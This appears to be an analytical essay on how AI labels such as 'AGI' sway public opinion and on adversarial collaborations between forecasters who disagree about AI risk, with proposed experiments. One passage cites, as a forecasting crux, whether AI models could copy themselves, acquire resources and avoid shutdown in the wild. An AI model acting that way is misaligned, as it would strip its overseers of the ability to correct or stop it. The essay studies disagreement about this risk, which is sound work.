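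Soutter and Mottus, in *"Global Warming" versus "Climate Change"*, then repeated the original comparison and did not find the effect. The journalist Jesse Singal, writing for the British Psychological Society, suggested that once an issue becomes politicized, holding the "wrong" view feels threatening, so people stick to their side whatever the issue is called. This is plausible, but it makes politics the reason the wording once mattered to Republicans and also the reason it stopped mattering. Both could be true if labels work best on people who haven't quite made up their minds. *Climate Change Versus Global Warming* (2016) gives this some support, because it found that labels had more effect on people whose beliefs didn't match their political identity.

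A term's political associations can also change. Sentient, a news site, reports that the pollster Frank Luntz once recommended "climate change" as the more neutral term. But Schuldt and colleagues found that, on their websites, conservative think tanks preferred "global warming" and liberal ones preferred "climate change". A researcher interviewed by Sentient thinks more people now worry about the climate because they can see it changing, not because of the language.

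Americans don't yet seem to have divided by party over AI as they did over the climate. On the main safety questions in the AI Policy Institute's poll, Democrats and Republicans were only two to six points apart. If the climate research is a guide, AI labels could have more effect now than they will later. Trump and Sanders use "superintelligence" in opposite ways, which may eventually tie the word to one party, and it would then affect each party's voters differently.

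### What people hear in "AGI"

Surveys that ask about AGI and superintelligence without randomly varying the label still give some idea of what the words suggest. In the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, Americans who saw no definitions gave median forecasts of two years until AGI exists and five years until human-level AI and superintelligence do. Many specialists use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean almost the same thing, but the public evidently doesn't. A poll about regulating AGI may therefore partly measure what people think of something they expect very soon.

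Some surveys also combine a label with a description. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked whether people supported banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". Someone who agrees may be reacting to the label, the description or both. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* uses the plainer terms "expert-level" and "superhuman", which avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't compare them with "AGI".

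Even the word "AI" brings different things to mind. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a survey in which the research firm Second Raven asked 500 Americans whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, then interviewed them about what they had been picturing. Of those who had considered only AI's effects on individuals, 62% said yes and 10% said no, compared with 31% and 39% of those who had also considered society. The firm didn't assign people to these groups, so they may have been different kinds of people. But the result suggests that labels could matter by changing what people picture. "AGI" may make someone think about the future of society when "AI" would have made her think about the chatbot that helps with her email, and her answer could change even though her opinions hadn't.

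### What a single session can't show

Most of these experiments had people read something once and measured their answers within minutes, but an investor may read the word "AGI" every day for years. Hou and colleagues point out that effects too small for their experiment to detect could build up with repetition, or could matter because so many people encounter the language. The effect could also wear off with repetition.

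The participants were also mostly members of the public recruited online. Legislators have to consider their advisers, donors and party, and investors can lose money by being wrong. Either group might pay less attention to a label than the participants did, or more because of how other people will react to it. An investor who considers the term "AGI" meaningless may still buy a company's shares on the day it announces AGI if she expects everybody else to buy them.

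AI researchers are easier to study than legislators. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers imagined that they worked at a company and believed its largest AI model had developed subjective experience. About 20% of the control group opposed the project, compared with 56% of the group told that it had no safeguards. Changing the facts produced this large difference with only about 180 researchers in each group, and the same method could test the effect of changing a label.

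A label can also affect policy without changing anyone's opinion. People drafting a bill may copy "frontier model" from an earlier law for convenience, and the term will then determine which companies have to file reports.

### An experiment on the labels

Every participant in the experiment would read the same description of one AI system, perhaps 200 words long, covering what it can do, how often it makes mistakes and what it costs. Five groups would then read one more sentence, "Some people call AI like this ___", with the blank filled by "AGI", "transformative AI", "a frontier model", "a normal technology" or "superintelligence". The sentence would be true for every label, even "superintelligence", which President Trump uses for all AI. A sixth group would see no label.

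The extra sentences should be as alike as possible. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports an experiment on AI regulation, is a good model because it described the options in parallel form, at similar length and in neutral words. The researchers should also leave out definitions of the labels, since a definition by itself can change people's beliefs. According to the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people read one of five short definitions of AI, and 21% said afterwards that their understanding of AI had changed.

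Participants would then answer three sets of questions in random order, none of which would use the labels:

- what the system can do now;
- how likely certain events are, such as unemployment above 10% within ten years;
- how strongly they support a specific law, such as one requiring a license that would delay new models by six months.

The pattern of answers would show what kind of work the label was doing.

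| What differs between labels | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The labels have little immediate effect, and the worry about smuggling shrinks |
| Beliefs about the system | The label adds to the description, or distorts it |
| Forecasts and support for the law | The label suggests a prediction, which may lead people to a policy |
| Only support for the law | The label suggests a recommendation directly |

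The third pattern would be hard to interpret, because people who come to favor a law may adjust their forecasts to justify it. The last one would be the clearest sign of smuggling, and the researchers could test it further by showing half of each group a short paragraph with the missing bridge premise. It could explain that whether to have the law depends on whether preventing a rare disaster is worth delaying useful products, and that people disagree about this. Suppose 50% support the law without a label and 58% support it after reading "AGI". If the figures are 51% and 52% among people who also read the paragraph, most of the label's effect depended on leaving the premise unstated. Writers could then largely prevent the effect by adding a few sentences.

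The experiment would need a lot of people. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of two groups that support the law, the usual formula for the number needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

An experiment with about 1,560 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level. All six groups would need roughly 9,400 people, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited over their three experiments. Testing whether the extra paragraph reduces a label's effect by five points would take about 3,100 people in each of four groups, so it might be sensible to test that with "AGI" alone. Checking whether Republicans and Democrats respond differently would take even more people.

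The researchers should also decide in advance how small an effect they would ignore. Otherwise, people who like the labels will take any statistically insignificant result as proof that wording doesn't matter.

To study the effect of repetition, the researchers could send some participants a weekly news summary for three months, using the same label each time, and question them again a month after the last summary. Legislators might not be willing to take part for that long, but some of their staff might.

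## Does separating the claims help settle disagreements?

A paragraph stating the missing premise might stop a label from swaying a member of the public. People who argue about AI for a living are a harder case, because they mostly know each other's premises and still disagree. The best test so far involves two works published in April 2025, *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology". That November, three of the people who wrote the first and both of those who wrote the second published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), listing eleven points of agreement.

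### A workshop that failed

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. There, Sayash Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini tried to find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then brought the wider group together and wrote a first draft from his conversations with them. The others rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views.

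One side had already partly separated its forecast from any recommendation. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming for predictive accuracy. The title still caused trouble, and in November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and their median dates were later. Readers who took 2027 for the median would have overestimated how far apart the two camps were.

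The term "strong AGI" had caused more confusion, because different people meant different things by it. The statement defined it as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, only faster and cheaper. Both sides could then agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it won't be one if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade.

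The second claim is close to true by definition. When an ordinary technology takes over a task, the people who did it can usually move to another, but strong AGI would be better than they are at learning the new task too. Still, signing was a concession for Narayanan and Kapoor, who had said two months earlier, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that no breakthrough should count against their view. Now they agreed that strong AGI within a decade would mean that their view had failed or was no longer useful. They think it might survive a more gradual route to strong AGI, however, and they doubt that any laboratory can build such a system without a long period of trial and error in the real world.

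In the joint statement, the word "normal" no longer carries a recommendation. It means that displaced workers can find other tasks, that automating one part of AI research only moves the bottleneck to another part, that AI works mostly as a tool, and that industries adopt it gradually. Kokotajlo could sign all of that without accepting any claim about how governments should treat AI. The recommendations appear later in the statement as separate points.

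### The eleven points

| Points | Kind of claim | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Prediction | AI is normal before strong AGI, and not normal if strong AGI comes within a decade | Whether strong AGI will come that soon, and whether a laboratory can build it |
| 3 | Prediction | AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much the scores reveal about real jobs |
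| 4 | Prediction | Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and AI may still botch everyday chores then | How long the botching will last |
| 5 | Prediction | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | How much more |
| 6 | Description, then policy | Nobody has solved alignment, so it can't be the only defense | Whether other controls would hold against superhuman AI |
| 7 | Policy | Today's AI must not run critical systems by itself | Whether people might safely hand over more later |
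| 8 and 9 | Policy | Companies should be open and accept audits, and governments need experts | Nothing stated |
| 10 | Value judgment | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
| 11 | Prediction, then policy | Rapid secret progress would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether self-improving AI would cause such progress |

Only the sixth point of the joint statement begins with a description of the present. This is odd, because Narayanan and Kapoor complained in their guide that the camps disagreed even about things anyone can observe, such as how fast people are adopting AI. The statement includes no attempt to settle that disagreement.

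The eleven points also leave out limits on who may have powerful AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose and which the two sides would have found hardest to agree on. Most of the shared policies make sense whether strong AGI is near or far. That is a good reason to adopt them, and the authors hoped that legislators would. But the authors could agree on audits without resolving their disagreement about the future.

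### One year later

The third point has held up well. The authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would beat the best humans on all the usual benchmarks, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize didn't launch until March 2026. Leading models scored under 1% at the launch. By November, ARC Prize had verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, though it scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The forecast was right. It could hardly have failed, since it said only that the result was possible, but skeptics of rapid progress had endorsed it.

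The fourth point has held up badly. All five authors expected that in early 2029 AI would "not be able to independently discover new science". In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" and their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

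On an ordinary reading, the forecast failed more than two years before its deadline. Someone could still defend it by saying that mathematics isn't science, or that a machine isn't independent if people tell it what to work on. Those defenses are possible because the forecast came with a fairly careful definition of strong AGI but no definition of "independently" or "new science".

Half of those who expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 no longer do. When the statement appeared, Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Eli Lifland's was 2035, all somewhat later than in April. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the forecasts revised after METR's November report on how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. The AI Futures Project now sees a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks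 by the end of 2027, according to *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). That level of ability is very close to "humans in the cloud".

Tadepalli explains why the same report needn't change the other side's views. METR measured how far AI speeds up AI research. People who expect slow progress usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to a machine that is superhuman at everything, because they think the second machine would need data from outside the laboratory. METR's report contains no evidence about that step. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same objection in the joint statement, so a careful reader could have predicted in 2025 that news of faster AI research would widen the disagreement between the two camps. Separating the claims had helped the joint statement's authors identify where they disagreed, but they said they were still working on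 a test that would settle it.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon improve itself, it will then far surpass people, and this will quickly transform the world. He points out that each claim combines a view about AI's direction with a view about speed and scale. A skeptic can therefore accept the direction but disagree about the timing.

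In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil that November, and they agreed much more than he had expected. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought either figure was high enough to require a serious plan, just as two people can give a risk different odds and both think it likely enough to support a law. They also disagreed about how well vastly more powerful AIs would treat people, and whether the niceness of today's models is much evidence about that. For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. These forecasts differ enough that a year of developments should be very informative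 about whose view is more accurate.

### Talking past each other

A few months before the joint statement, the same two camps had a much less productive exchange in writing. In the summer of 2025, the AI Futures Project attacked six theses from "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor, who attribute this critique to the blogger Scott Alexander, answered in their guide that it "mostly talks past us" and that his cruxes weren't theirs. They declined to respond point by point because they thought they would probably talk past him too.

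Some of the disagreement was avoidable, because both sides used "adoption" for different ways that doctors use AI. Alexander's team cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and Alexander, who is a doctor, found the figure plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both sides would learn more from a survey of how often AI had changed a doctor's choice of treatment in the past month than from more essays.

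The two sides also meant different things by "human performance". Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't outdo trained people at forecasting elections. Alexander's team replied that evolution on the African savanna would not have favored the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools as part of their ability, so the limits of the unaided brain were irrelevant. Chalmers's method would have worked well here. With the term "human performance" barred, both sides could bet on whether an AI will beat a trained team with ordinary software at forecasting, for example, the next fifty national elections.

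Clearer words would have helped less with the rest of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had used hospitals' caution as evidence that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Alexander's team thinks the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and their scenario depends mainly on AI laboratories, governments and armies, so an agreed figure for hospitals wouldn't change their minds. They call self-improving AI the "key point of disagreement" and were surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a side issue. Both sides understood the term but disagreed about how the world works.

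### Eight weeks on the end of the world

A larger, earlier experiment showed how hard such disagreements can be to resolve. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers recruited 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events.

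The organizers' definition of existential catastrophe left little room for a dispute over words. It covered human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator, to summarize each other's views and look for the points on which their disagreement depended.

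| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI surpassing people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of world economic growth above 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
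| Year AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Argument explained little of even the small change in forecasts of catastrophe. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between them.

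Breaking "AI risk" into parts showed where the two groups disagreed. Both thought very capable AI would probably arrive this century, and they roughly agreed about the chance of something terrible in the next thousand years. They disagreed about how soon, and about whether such AI would come to have goals that led it to kill everyone. A debate between "skeptics" and "the concerned" would have hidden most of this, and some of the skeptics objected to their label. One said that a 1% risk was high. Another thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy.

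The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Chance of a yes | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
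|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, skeptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap between them | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. A no would narrow it, and both of them think a no is more likely. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to close about 5% of the gap, even though this was one of the best questions anyone had found after eight weeks of work.

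Other questions would make the disagreement worse. Suppose that by 2030 at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk. The concerned group would be greatly reassured, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts, because they didn't trust those researchers' judgment. Participants also disagreed about what explosive economic growth would show. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. These opinions didn't follow the division between the two groups. Some took such growth as a sign that people had AI under control, and others as a sign of how powerful AI had become.

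*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that when theories are very different, a test on which they all make predictions may concern something peripheral to each. Benchmark scores may be a similar case in AI, because everyone can forecast them but hardly anyone's view of the distant future depends on them.

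The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 under a new title, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The new subtitle referred to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration and dropped the earlier mention of its "potential".

In the earlier tournament, in 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that year found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress. The two camps had often agreed about the near future and had often both been wrong, just as the joint statement was wrong about new science.

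### When values choose the facts

Separating facts from values helps most if people can then judge the facts independently of their values. The psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto found in 2013 that people often don't. People who thought an act was more immoral in itself expected it to do less good and more harm. In one experiment, participants read an essay arguing that capital punishment was inherently right or wrong. The essays didn't discuss its effects, but reading them changed participants' beliefs about its harms and benefits.

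Someone who thinks building a machine smarter than people is wrong in itself may overestimate the chance that it will escape, and someone who thinks governments are wrong to restrict software may underestimate that chance. If they write their values and forecasts in separate columns, the values will already have influenced the forecasts. An outsider can still use the columns to see when all of a person's factual beliefs happen to favor the policy she wants, though she may sincerely hold those beliefs.

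In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the social sciences. About 34% reported that somebody had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and the rest said it was complicated. None said that the results favored the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their minds enough. The results can't usually have favored both sides, so some of these scholars were probably fooling themselves, although people whose theories did badly may also have been less willing to answer the survey.

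Research on conspiracy theories offers more hopeful evidence. Earlier experiments had found that a conversation with an AI, tailored to a person's own reasons, durably reduced belief in a conspiracy theory. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports that this works even when people think they are talking to a human. These results show that values can influence factual beliefs without making them impossible to change, although many psychologists had supposed that believers want to believe and would dismiss any evidence. But conspiracy theorists are usually wrong about something that has already happened, while a disagreement about AI in 2035 concerns facts that no chatbot has yet.

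### Why did the joint statement succeed?

The two projects differed most in the questions they addressed. Carlini's group asked mainly about the next few years, when neither side expected the world to change very much, while the forecasters in the 2023 collaboration had to agree about 2100. Carlini's group did define its terms, but that is unlikely to explain the different results, because the 2023 collaboration defined its terms even more strictly and had moderators, paid participants and far more time.

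The two projects also measured success differently. Rosenberg and colleagues recorded whether people changed their minds. The joint statement describes views its authors already held, and none of them reports having been persuaded of anything. Clear terms probably helped them notice how much they agreed. That is valuable when the public thinks of them as opposites, but it is easier than getting people who disagree to agree.

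Carlini's mediation may deserve more credit than the definition. Without a mediator, one of the same camps had written a rebuttal and the other had refused to answer it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have had good results with moderated conversations, holding 8 to 10 in a year, because people talking live can ask stupid questions and find out at once what the other person meant. The arbiters whom Isch and colleagues questioned described calming people down, following up with busy collaborators and sometimes negotiating with each side separately. One arbiter analyzed the data without knowing which condition was which.

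Goodwill is just as plausible an explanation. Before they signed the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that common ground on policy mattered more to them than shared beliefs, so they had a reason to look for policies they could agree on. People also choose whether to take part in such projects. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and was closely involved in the reply, but he isn't a co-author of the joint statement. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and heard back only from those whose projects had reached publication or nearly had, not from anyone who had abandoned a collaboration. A group that edits a text until everyone is satisfied will also tend to drop whatever any member can't accept.

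### Pairs of opponents

A controlled comparison could distinguish between these explanations. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) offers a model. It recruited people with mainstream or skeptical beliefs about Covid-19 and climate change, and compared a debate between two AIs with advice from a single AI that argued for the right answer half the time. It measured accuracy as well as changes in belief, which matters because a method could lead people to agree on something false.

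For AI policy, researchers could recruit pairs of people who disagree about, say, a licensing law, and give every pair two hours. They would assign the pairs at random to one of four conditions:

- an ordinary discussion, with labels such as "AGI" and "normal technology" allowed;
- the same discussion with a moderator;
- a discussion without the labels, in which the pair write down their descriptions, predictions and value judgments separately;
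- that discussion with a moderator.

Afterwards, the researchers would question the two people in each pair separately and check whether they named the same issue as their main disagreement. They would also compare each person's forecasts and support for the law before and after. If the pairs who separated their claims did better whether or not they had a moderator, the improvement would be due to the method. If only the moderated pairs improved, Carlini's role was probably the important one. If all the groups improved equally, that would suggest that two hours of polite conversation is enough.

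If 30% of pairs without separated claims named the same issue, the researchers would need about 90 of these pairs and 90 with separated claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. That is about 360 people, many more than the 22 who took part in 2023, but each would be needed for an afternoon instead of two months. Testing whether a moderator helps *more* when the claims are separate would take about four times as many people.

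Two additions to the study would test the remaining explanations. The researchers could offer a random half of the people they invite a much larger fee, which should bring in some who would otherwise refuse to meet with someone they disagree with. If separating the claims worked only at the lower fee, the method would depend on willing volunteers. They could also have half the participants make their forecasts before learning which law the forecasts bear on. If supporters and opponents of the law differed less in those forecasts than in the ones made by the other half, values had been shaping the other half's forecasts.

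Each pair should discuss one question about the next year and one about 2050, because the difference between Carlini's group and the 2023 forecasters may be due to the dates they considered. A year later, the researchers could score the one-year forecasts and check whether the pairs who had come to agree were also right more often.
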